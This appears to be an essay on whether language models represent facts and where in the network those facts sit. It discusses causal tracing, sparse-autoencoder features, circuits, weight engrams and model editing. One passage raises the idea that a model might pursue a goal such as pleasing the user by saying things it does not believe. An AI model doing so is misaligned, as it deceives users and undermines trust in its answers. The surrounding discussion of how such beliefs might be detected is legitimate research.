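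Yetman, citing van Gelder and Anthony Chemero, mentions feedback loops of this kind as a way for organisms to manage without representations. But the governor seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. The angle of its arms carries information about the engine's speed, though imperfectly. The valve responds to the angle in the right direction, the engine keeps its speed under many different loads, and the arms are part of the mechanism. The governor even seems able to misrepresent the speed. If rust held the arms at 60° while the engine was running slowly, the valve would stay nearly shut, as it does when the engine runs fast.

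Chemero argued in 2000 that, on a reasonable definition, systems like the governor do contain representations, but that explanations of them may be better without the concept. The equation already predicts what the arms will do, and calling their angle a representation of the governor's speed adds no further prediction.

Another response is to require that a representation stand in for something absent. Yetman suggests this in explaining the information condition, saying that representations allow us to think about what isn't immediately present. The governor's arms would fail this test because they are always in contact with the engine. Othello-GPT would pass because its input contains only moves, not the board. A model that answers "Seattle" would also pass if it has a state for the city before it produces the word.

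Chemero's point also applies to networks, since we have their complete equations and can calculate every output from them. But while one line of mathematics explains the governor's behaviour under any load, a language model's equations have billions of terms, and working through them for one prompt tells us almost nothing about the next. Saying that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board explains its moves in millions of games. Yetman defends representations on the same ground, using Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. A physical account would have to explain each route separately, whereas the squirrel's goals and its sense of the layout explain them all.

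This is a strong reason to use the idea of representation where it works. But it doesn't establish claim 6, because the case for the idea depends on how good the alternatives are. A simpler description of a network that didn't mention what its states stand for would weaken that case.

### Memorising and looking up

Some critics suspect that language models work like look-up tables, which list inputs with their answers, as a printed multiplication table does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, now known as "Blockhead", with a stored reply to everything an examiner could ask. It would converse like an adult but understand nothing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats the claim that language models are like Blockhead as a null hypothesis for experiments to refute. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because networks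 can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn.

Yetman's argument against it has four steps:

1. A look-up table cannot answer a question that is not on its list. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has nothing to say about 13 × 12.
2. Language models sometimes answer questions that were not in their training data.
3. So they do not always look up their answers.
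4. The only serious alternative is that they process representations.

Yetman cites two experiments for the second step. Li and colleagues left out of the training data every Othello game that began with one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games of every kind. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 sixty examples that paired the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked about colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, although it could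 hardly have seen these pairs before.

The first three steps are convincing. Goldstein and Levinstein add a case in which a network changes its method during training. A small model learning modular addition (adding as on a clock face) first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later it developed a general method, which in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it then did well on new examples too. It answered the training examples perfectly both before and after the change, so no one could tell from those answers which method it was using.

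The fourth step is weaker. The one-weight model answers 10 to the input 5, which was not among its examples, but people who doubt that the governor represents speed can also doubt that this model represents anything. Yetman concedes that success in a new situation doesn't establish a representation. In his example, Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have a map in her head, or she may just have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in town. So for Othello-GPT, the evidence of representation comes from the interventions on its activations. Patel and Pavlick examined only GPT-3's answers, so their experiment supports the idea of a colour space inside the model much less directly.

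Defenders of the look-up view can also suggest that language models use a fuzzy table, which groups similar inputs together. Such a table might give "kitty", which it doesn't contain, the French translation of "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that these groups are representations of features of the input. This seems right, but it blurs the contrast between look-up and representation on which the argument relies. A line in a file that gives the Space Needle's location as Seattle is an entry in a table, and it is also clearly a stored representation. Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that memorising is compatible with representing if representation only requires carrying information.

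Yetman claims only that language models do not always look things up, and does not explain when they do. Factual recall requires some memorising, since no rule leads from the name "Space Needle" to Seattle. A model can generalise only over the ways of asking the question. If it completed one exact sentence and failed on every paraphrase, a table entry for that sentence would explain its behaviour. If it answers however the question is worded, it must treat many different sentences alike, and Yetman's reasoning then applies to factual recall.

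### Corresponding to the world

Claim 4 concerns what a state does for the system that contains it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the functional sense of representation. He distinguishes it from a relational sense, in which a scientific model represents something because parts of the model correspond to parts of the thing. For example, in an equation that predicts people's weight from their height, one number corresponds to how much weight rises with each centimetre. Physicists have also modelled flowing liquids with points that move in discrete steps on a flat grid. That model reproduces the large-scale flow, but water is not made of grid points. Duede calls a model fine-grained if we can say what most of its parts mean in terms of the thing it models, and highly idealised if we cannot.

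Duede thinks it trivial that networks represent in the functional sense, and accepts that their inputs and outputs correspond to things in the world, such as a height in centimetres. The question is whether anything in between does. We cannot tell by looking, and Duede argues that the indirect evidence is not good enough either:

- Networks for recognising images have layers, like the brain's visual cortex. But in the cortex roughly ten times as much information flows backwards as forwards, and these networks have no such backward flow.
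- Heat maps may show that a network responds to an eagle's beak and white head. They may equally mislead, since networks often rely on accidental cues such as the blurred background of wildlife photographs.
- Each layer applies a function to the output of the one before. Combining functions is not the same as combining concepts, so this does not show that edges become shapes and shapes become eagles.
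- Each unit takes part in computing everything. Adding one training example, or simply training again, changes what every unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect a unit to have a meaning of its own.

Duede concludes that we have no general justification for assuming that single units, or even sets or layers of units, represent particular features of the world, and that scientists should treat networks as highly idealised models.

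The retraining argument is the most distinctive, but it is weaker than it seems. In the two-weight model, the direction that stores the memory of $a$ depends on what else the model learns, but it is definite in any given version. Similarly, the word "dog" has a definite meaning even though English speakers could have used a different word for dogs.

Later findings have weakened Duede's conclusion about sets of units. The direction that Nanda and colleagues found in Othello-GPT corresponds to who holds a square, and changing it has the same effect as changing the board would. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, for the names of places and events. For names outside their training data, the probes recovered a recognisable map of the world and the order of events. Gurnee and Tegmark also reported individual neurons that track position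 in space or time. Researchers have since extracted many candidate features from larger models with sparse autoencoders, programs that represent each set of activations as a combination of a few directions.

These findings don't provide the general justification that Duede asked for. The map of places came from probes, which can show that an internal state corresponds to something but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that models that do well on existing tests, including navigation tests, vary in how coherent their internal picture is. Other researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by applying thousands of narrow rules to the board rather than a few principles. So a claim that a state corresponds to a feature of the world now needs evidence about that particular state in that particular network, and such evidence sometimes exists.

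It also remains unclear whether a language model's states correspond to the world or to text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models, as models, represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed, and do not represent the world directly. On this view, a model that links the Space Needle to Seattle has captured what a suitable text would contain, and the link matches the building's real location only because the people who wrote the training text knew where it was.

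### Whether the model believes it

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model can literally think that, for example, the Space Needle is in Seattle. They consider evidence from the model's internal representations and from its dispositions to act. They conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but that it is an open question whether their dispositions are stable enough for beliefs and desires. How much each kind of evidence matters depends on which theory of belief one accepts.

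For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right part in producing the system's behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed tests for such a state in a language model, including accuracy, coherence and use. Williams and colleagues point out that a state can meet these tests to a greater or lesser degree, so whether a model has such a state may not have a yes-or-no answer.

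On a dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold a related view, on which a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Neither view requires looking inside the network. To test whether a model believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle, we can ask where it is in many different ways, ask which state it is in, and see whether the model corrects someone who puts it in Portland. On these views, a model that passes has the belief, whether its weights store the fact separately or mixed in with everything else. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that people would have no beliefs if their brains stored information in a distributed way, but that argument doesn't apply to these views, which don't require a belief to be a separate item inside the believer.

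The standard objection to dispositionalism is Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that looks up its answers in a complete list. It has all the right dispositions, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. However, a list of every possible 20-word question from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁸⁰ entries, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ would remain. So a dispositionalist can often use a system's physical size and range of behaviour to rule out a complete list. This doesn't answer the production question, since knowing that a model does not use a list does not tell us what it does instead.

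A more practical difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. They also suggest that a model might pursue a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, by saying things it does not believe. A representationalist would try to find the unspoken belief in the activations, as researchers have tried to do with truth probes. A dispositionalist would look for situations in which a truthful answer would not please the user, for instance by telling the model that the user wants to catch it out, and would treat its answers there as better evidence of its beliefs.

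## How researchers assign a fact or skill to a place in a network

Anyone who thinks a belief requires an internal state has to look for that state among a language model's billions of weights and the new activations it produces for each prompt. Researchers narrow the search by corrupting an input and checking which of the original activations restore the answer when put back, by finding directions that respond to one kind of input, or by calculating which part of the weights the model uses for certain inputs. They may describe any of these results as finding where the model does something, but a step in a calculation, a direction and a part of the weights support different claims.

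### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. It starts from a fact that the model already gets right, such as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and consists of three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
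3. In the restored run, they leave the noise in place but put back one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model then carries on as normal from there.

If $o$ is the right answer, the effect of the restored vector, which they call its indirect effect, is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In the Space Needle example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the noise lowered it by 0.922. A restoration that raised the probability to 0.462 would have an indirect effect of 0.461, half of that drop. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in this example) because a single feed-forward layer usually contributes little.

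Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. They also found strong effects just before the answer, as expected, because the prediction comes from the vector there. The strong effect at the end of the name was a new finding. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward module recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the output of attention.

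A restored vector might matter only because later layers do something with it. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at one layer but froze the later feed-forward modules at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. So the feed-forward modules in the middle layers seem to do something essential with the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules take in a vector for the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

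This is good evidence for a version of claim 5, in which the place is a step in the calculation, but weaker evidence about one particular fact. A model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence continues "is in the city of" or "was designed by". Restoring that vector can bring back "Seattle", but it would also bring back anything else the model had computed about the building by then. So causal tracing does not separate the building's location from its architect, and claim 3 would require that separation.

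Causal tracing changes activations, so it doesn't directly show where the weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues tested that further inference by editing the weights. Causal tracing can show that restoring a vector is enough to repair a damaged run, but not that the model needs that vector in an undamaged run, since other vectors might carry the same information.

An average can also hide differences between facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. Many had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods had used. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a trace may show where training put a fact, but not that the fact had to be there.

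Researchers still use the method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that write by filling in hidden words, and finds the same site, at the last token of the subject's name in the early to middle layers. The peak there is lower than in models that write from left to right, even for facts both kinds of model predict with similar confidence, which suggests that recall is more spread out. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward modules and use only a few for each token. It measures the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a chosen wrong one, instead of the probability of the right answer. After "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", for example, it compares "Virginia" with "Milan". Researchers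 can therefore use the measurement to explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

### Features that mark a name as known

Causal tracing shows where a vector matters but not what it contains. Sparse autoencoders address this second question. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately to rebuild the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $a_j$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of directions:

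$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the number of features in use. Because only a few features can be active at once, the autoencoder does best if each direction corresponds to something that recurs in the text. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

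The AI company Anthropic extracted millions of such features from a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some responded to a particular person, city or chemical element, whether it was named, described in another language or shown in a picture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how the researchers decided that one of these was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature had to respond to the bridge (sensitivity), be most active only for that bridge and not for bridges or landmarks generally (specificity), and affect what the model wrote (causal efficacy). When the researchers greatly increased the feature's activity, a technique called steering, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, even naming it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

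Recognition is a good test of these methods, because a model should decline to answer when it cannot recognise a name, instead of inventing an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they excluded the rest.

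They then recorded how often each feature was active at the last token of the name. A feature active for 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.65. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the features whose lowest score across the four was highest, to avoid picking a feature that detected only unfamiliar basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature was also active more often for the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

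The researchers found the features in a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and tested them in the version that Google had trained further to chat. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-name direction to the activations made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, while adding the known-name direction slightly reduced how often it declined. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the known-name direction was added. For comparison, the researchers also steered the model with random features. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, the model declined much less often.

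Ferrando and colleagues also examined how the features affect recall. Some attention heads (separate units of attention within a layer) collect an entity's attributes from its name and bring them to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, even for famous names, and turning up the known-name feature increased it. The same features could therefore affect both whether the model answers and whether it can retrieve the information it needs.

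### Tracing a circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to map how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximate the original feed-forward layers. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

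One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, one path led from Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and another path was more direct. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for a representation in the sense of claim 4, because the answer changed as expected if the features represent those states. As with Othello-GPT's board, though, the Texas features are activations, and the experiment didn't identify the weights that produce them.

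Lindsey and colleagues found a similar circuit behind refusals to guess. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented name, plays, the model declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active, driven mainly by features that are active for almost any question from a user, so declining seems to be the default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess.

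The circuit may also explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model may therefore have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as though it also knew his papers. This would explain why it guesses about Karpathy but apologises when asked about a less famous researcher.

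Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' usual activity, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

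### Whether the model normally uses the feature

Changing a network's answer by steering a feature very strongly doesn't show that the network normally uses that feature. If researchers push the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, the changed answer may come from parts of the network that the feature doesn't usually affect.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features at the values that they take on ordinary prompts. They paired a question about an unknown entity with a matched question about a known one. In what they call installation, they copied the feature's value from the unknown case to the known one and checked whether the model became more likely to decline. In removal, they copied it the other way. The strength of installation is

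$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{E[\,Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

where $Y$ is how often the model declines, $c_0$ is the question about the known entity, $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the feature's values in the known and unknown cases, and $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary difference between the two cases. Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 80% of those about unknown ones, a difference of 70 points. If installing the feature raises the 10% to 17%, then $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 7/70, or 0.1.

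Che and Li confirmed that the unknown-name feature separates known from unknown names and that strong steering makes the model decline to answer. But setting the two published features to their normal values reproduced only a small fraction of the usual difference in behaviour between known and unknown names. The model's behaviour changed substantially only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The same test did detect an effect when applied to a direction for refusing instructions, so the weak result is probably not a fault of the test.

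Che and Li found a better case in a skill, making a verb agree with its subject, so that "The nurse" leads to "is" and "The nurses" to "are". Other researchers had identified 147 features involved in this skill in the small model Pythia-70M. Setting all of these features to their natural values reproduced much of the difference between singular and plural, even for nouns that nobody had used to find the features. They also damaged the model at an earlier point and restored the features later, much as in causal tracing, and this brought back much of the lost behaviour. How well it worked depended on how the values were written into the activations, so even this result holds for a particular intervention.

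Che and Li's finding counts against the strongest reading of the name features, in which one direction determines whether the model answers. The features could still have a role, since replacing one part of a network may change little if other parts carry the same information. The result from changing the weights is harder to reconcile with theirs, since blocking the unknown-name direction made the model decline to answer much less often. But that change affected every layer, and it also removed part of some other features, because features in superposition overlap slightly. This could account for some of the effect.

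*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives a clearer example of information that a model hardly uses. In a version of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 billion weights, a simple probe could tell famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly. Yet of 2,520 answers about athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged, although the athletes included 42 who do not exist and 42 about whom the models knew nothing. The models confidently made up biographies even though their activations clearly indicated that the name was unfamiliar. Under the definition in claim 4, this state does not represent the name as unfamiliar for deciding whether to answer, because the model does not use it in that decision.

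Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for whole components instead of directions. In ten models from five families, they measured whether the model leaned toward answering or admitting uncertainty before it wrote anything. They took its score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first word of an admission such as "Unsure". The sign of this difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases on average.

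They then gave each attention head and feed-forward layer an adjustable dial between 0 and 1. They tuned all the dials together so that the model would lean towards answering when it could and declining when it couldn't, and added pressure to turn every dial up or, separately, down. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure. The components whose dials did not made up the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of all components, with a median of 5.2%.

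Within the circuit, components that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. On average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost stopped the models from declining questions they could answer, but amplifying the declining components even a thousandfold did little to stop them from answering questions they couldn't.

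This supports claim 5 for a skill, since a small set of components has a large effect on whether the model answers. But the tuning rewarded better decisions, so it may have picked out some components that the model doesn't normally rely on but that would improve it if adjusted. The circuit and the known-name feature, which is active for basketball players, films and cities, both concern the general skill of recognising whether a question is answerable. Neither is a memory of a particular entity, so neither supports claim 3 for a single fact.

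### Engrams in the weights

Causal tracing, features and circuits mostly describe what happens while a model processes a prompt. Kwon and colleagues look for a lasting trace in the weights. They write equations based on the four criteria that neuroscientists use for engram cells in mice: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity.

Take one layer, with weights $W_0$ before learning and $W_1$ afterwards, and let $\Delta W$ be the difference. The target inputs $X^+$ are those that involve the memory, such as pictures of cats, and the reference inputs $X^-$ are those that do not, such as pictures of the other nine classes. The engram $W^+$ should then meet these conditions as closely as possible:

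- Sufficiency: adding $W^+$ to the untrained weights makes the layer respond to cats as the trained layer does.
- Necessity: subtracting $W^+$ from the trained weights makes the layer respond to cats as the untrained layer did.
- Specificity: neither adding nor subtracting it changes the response to anything else.
- Reactivation: the comparison uses the layer's internal sums, not just the network's final answer.

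If we square the failures to meet these conditions and add them up, the total is

$$2\,\|(W^+ - \Delta W)X^+\|^2 + 2\,\|W^+X^-\|^2$$

The first term is large if the engram fails to reproduce what learning did for cats, and the second is large if it affects other pictures. The smallest total occurs at $W^+ = \Delta W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$. Researchers often do not have the weights from before training, and Kwon and colleagues argue that random starting weights contain little worth preserving anyway. They therefore treat the starting weights as zero, so that $\Delta W$ becomes the whole of the trained weights $W$:

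$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

$\Sigma^+$ is the sum of the target inputs' outer products. An input's outer product is a square grid containing the product of every pair of its numbers, including each number with itself. $\Sigma^-$ is the same sum for the reference inputs. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. With a single weight, the formula multiplies the weight by the target's share of the total squared input. In a larger layer, it does something similar for each direction, mostly preserving the weights along directions where the target inputs are large and the reference inputs are close to zero.

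The calculation needs only one pass through the data, and the researchers can subtract the result at any strength. On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, they tested how closely a network with one class subtracted resembled a network retrained without that class. They compared the two networks' accuracy on the removed class, the remaining classes and a test set, and combined the gaps into a score where 1 is a perfect match. Two retrained networks that differed only in their random starting points scored 0.999 against each other. Subtracting the whole engram scored 0.930, below the 0.952 for ordinary further training on the other classes. Subtracting 60% of it, the best strength found in a search, scored 0.984, higher than every alternative they tried.

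The ranking changed when they examined the network's internal activations. Subtracting the whole engram matched the retrained networks best, while the 60% version did worse than several alternatives. If subtraction simply returned the network to the state it would have been in without the class, the same strength should be best on both measures. So the engram is a useful approximation, but only an approximation, of what training on the class contributed.

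Facts in a language model were harder. Kwon and colleagues further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They then tried to remove a tenth of this material. A memorisation score of 0 means the model repeats the removed text no more than a model that never trained on it. For the other measures, higher is better.

| Method | Overall | Exact memorisation (lower is better) | Privacy | Utility |
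|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram, strength varied by layer | 0.818 | 0.028 | 0.645 | 0.926 |
| AltPO | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| NPO | 0.944 | 0.095 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| SimNPO | 0.945 | 0.104 | 0.923 | 0.971 |

The other three methods retrain the model repeatedly, which Kwon and colleagues estimate takes about 30 times as much computation. The engram method was best at stopping the model from repeating the removed text word for word, but it trailed on privacy and general usefulness, and overall. The privacy score measures whether statistical tests can distinguish the model from one that never saw the material. A low score may mean that some of the learning remains, or that the subtraction itself left a detectable disturbance.

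They also checked where in the weights the engram mattered. Subtracting it only from the query, key and gate weights gave the same overall score as subtracting it everywhere. Query and key weights determine which tokens attend to which, and gate weights control what passes through the feed-forward part. Subtracting it from all the other weights instead gave only 0.238. This supports claim 5 for certain types of weight, although these types occur in every layer. It does not show that those weights contain the facts, because damaging the weights that control what the model looks up could make a fact unavailable while leaving information about it elsewhere.

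The experiments are good evidence for claim 2, since subtracting the part changes the performance, and for claim 3, since most other performance survives. Separation is a matter of degree, though. In an image classifier with 100 classes, removing one class lowered accuracy on closely related classes by 0.80 percentage points on average and hardly affected the others. The drop was larger when the inputs of two related classes were more alike. The engram for maple trees is therefore less separate from the one for oaks than from the one for dolphins. Claim 4 needs more evidence, because the formula uses only the weights and the inputs, without considering what the weights represent about cats. A part that merely helped the network detect fur might pass the same tests.

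### One network, several traces

The two-weight network makes it possible to check what the formula finds. Its weights are (2.2, −0.4), and it answers 1 to the input $a$ = (0.6, 0.8) and 2 to the input $b$ = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that $a$ is the target and $b$ the reference. The grids are

$$\Sigma^+ = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^- = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

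They add up to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which is its own inverse, so the formula reduces to $W\Sigma^+$. The result is (0.6, 0.8), the share we put in for $a$ when we built the network. As before, subtracting it brings the answer to $a$ to 0 without changing the answer to $b$.

Now leave the network exactly as it is and use $c$ = (1, 0) as the reference instead. $\Sigma^-$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the inverse of the sum is

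$$(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 2.125\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W\Sigma^+$, which is again (0.6, 0.8), by this grid gives (0, 1.25). Subtracting that from the weights leaves (2.2, −1.65). The answer to $a$ is again 0, and the answer to $c$ is still 2.2, but the answer to $b$ has risen from 2 to 2.75.

Both results are correct. The part that serves $a$ and not $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the part that serves $a$ and not $c$ is (0, 1.25). The weights are the same in both calculations, so the network does not have a single trace of $a$ that stays the same whatever we compare it with. Likewise, the engram for cats in CIFAR-10 is the part that distinguishes cats from the other nine classes, and a reference set that included lions could give a different one.

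If we use both $b$ and $c$ as references, no part of the weights can affect the answer to $a$ without also affecting the answer to $b$ or $c$, because two weights cannot set the answers to three inputs independently. The formula then gives a compromise, (0.3, 0.8). Subtracting it from the weights lowers the answer to $a$ from 1 to 0.18, raises the answer to $b$ to 2.24 and lowers the answer to $c$ to 1.9. Large networks have many more dimensions, but they also store many more memories, so a similar compromise is likely there too.

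Treating the starting weights as zero causes a different problem. Suppose the network started at (0.6, 0.8), and so answered 1 to $a$ before any training. Training it only on $b$ then moves the weights by (1.6, −1.2), which brings them to (2.2, −0.4) again. The formula for trained weights still gives (0.6, 0.8) as the engram of $a$, although the network has never trained on $a$. Using the actual change in the weights instead gives (0, 0), which is right if a trace has to come from a past example.

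Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say their method identifies a part of the trained network by its function and does not reconstruct what happened in training. Kwon's notes on the project, *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, use a different definition, under which any memory a system stores must lie in the change from the old weights to the new ones. Under that definition, the part the formula finds is a memory only to the extent that it does not come from the starting weights.

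The Llama model had already learned a great deal of language before it trained on the invented authors. Because the formula is linear in the weights, its result has one part from those earlier weights and another from the change that the new material caused. Subtracting the result therefore also removes some of what the earlier weights do with questions of that kind, which may be one reason the model lost some of its general usefulness.

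Kwon and colleagues got much worse results when they used only the change, although doing so would seem to fix this. The overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and the memorisation score rose from 0.028 to 0.617. Their explanation is that altering one layer changes the inputs to the next, so calculating the correction for each layer separately no longer gives the right result, and errors accumulate through the network. Using zero as the starting point avoids this problem, because the aim is then for each layer to give no response to the target inputs, whatever the other layers do. The difference between the model's old and new weights must still contain a record of what it learned about the invented authors, because nothing else changed.

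## Whether knowing the place helps to change the capability

De Brigard's defence of traces relies on the idea that something between an experience and its recall matters if intervening on it changes what the person recalls. This suggests a practical test. If finding a trace shows where to intervene, a researcher who knows where a network holds a fact should be better at changing it than one who doesn't. Many researchers already work on this assumption. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), "locate-then-edit" has become one of the main approaches to changing what a model knows. Researchers first find where the fact seems to be, then change the weights there.

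### Edits that work almost anywhere

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from the average results of causal tracing, which restores single activations in a damaged run. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward module so that the vector for a subject leads to a new property. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts the success of edits fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated this at nine different layers and scored each edit by

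$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, since facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so these facts were slightly harder to change. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

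ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the differences between layers must come mostly from the last layer, where the method does worse. Nearly every edit succeeds at the other layers, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with noise added to the subject's name, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

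A successful edit also doesn't show where the old fact was stored. For example, a model might multiply its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$. Both weights start at 1, and training changes only $u$, to 2, so the model learns to answer 2 to the input 1. Setting $v$ to 3 changes the answer to 6, even though everything the model learned is in $u$.

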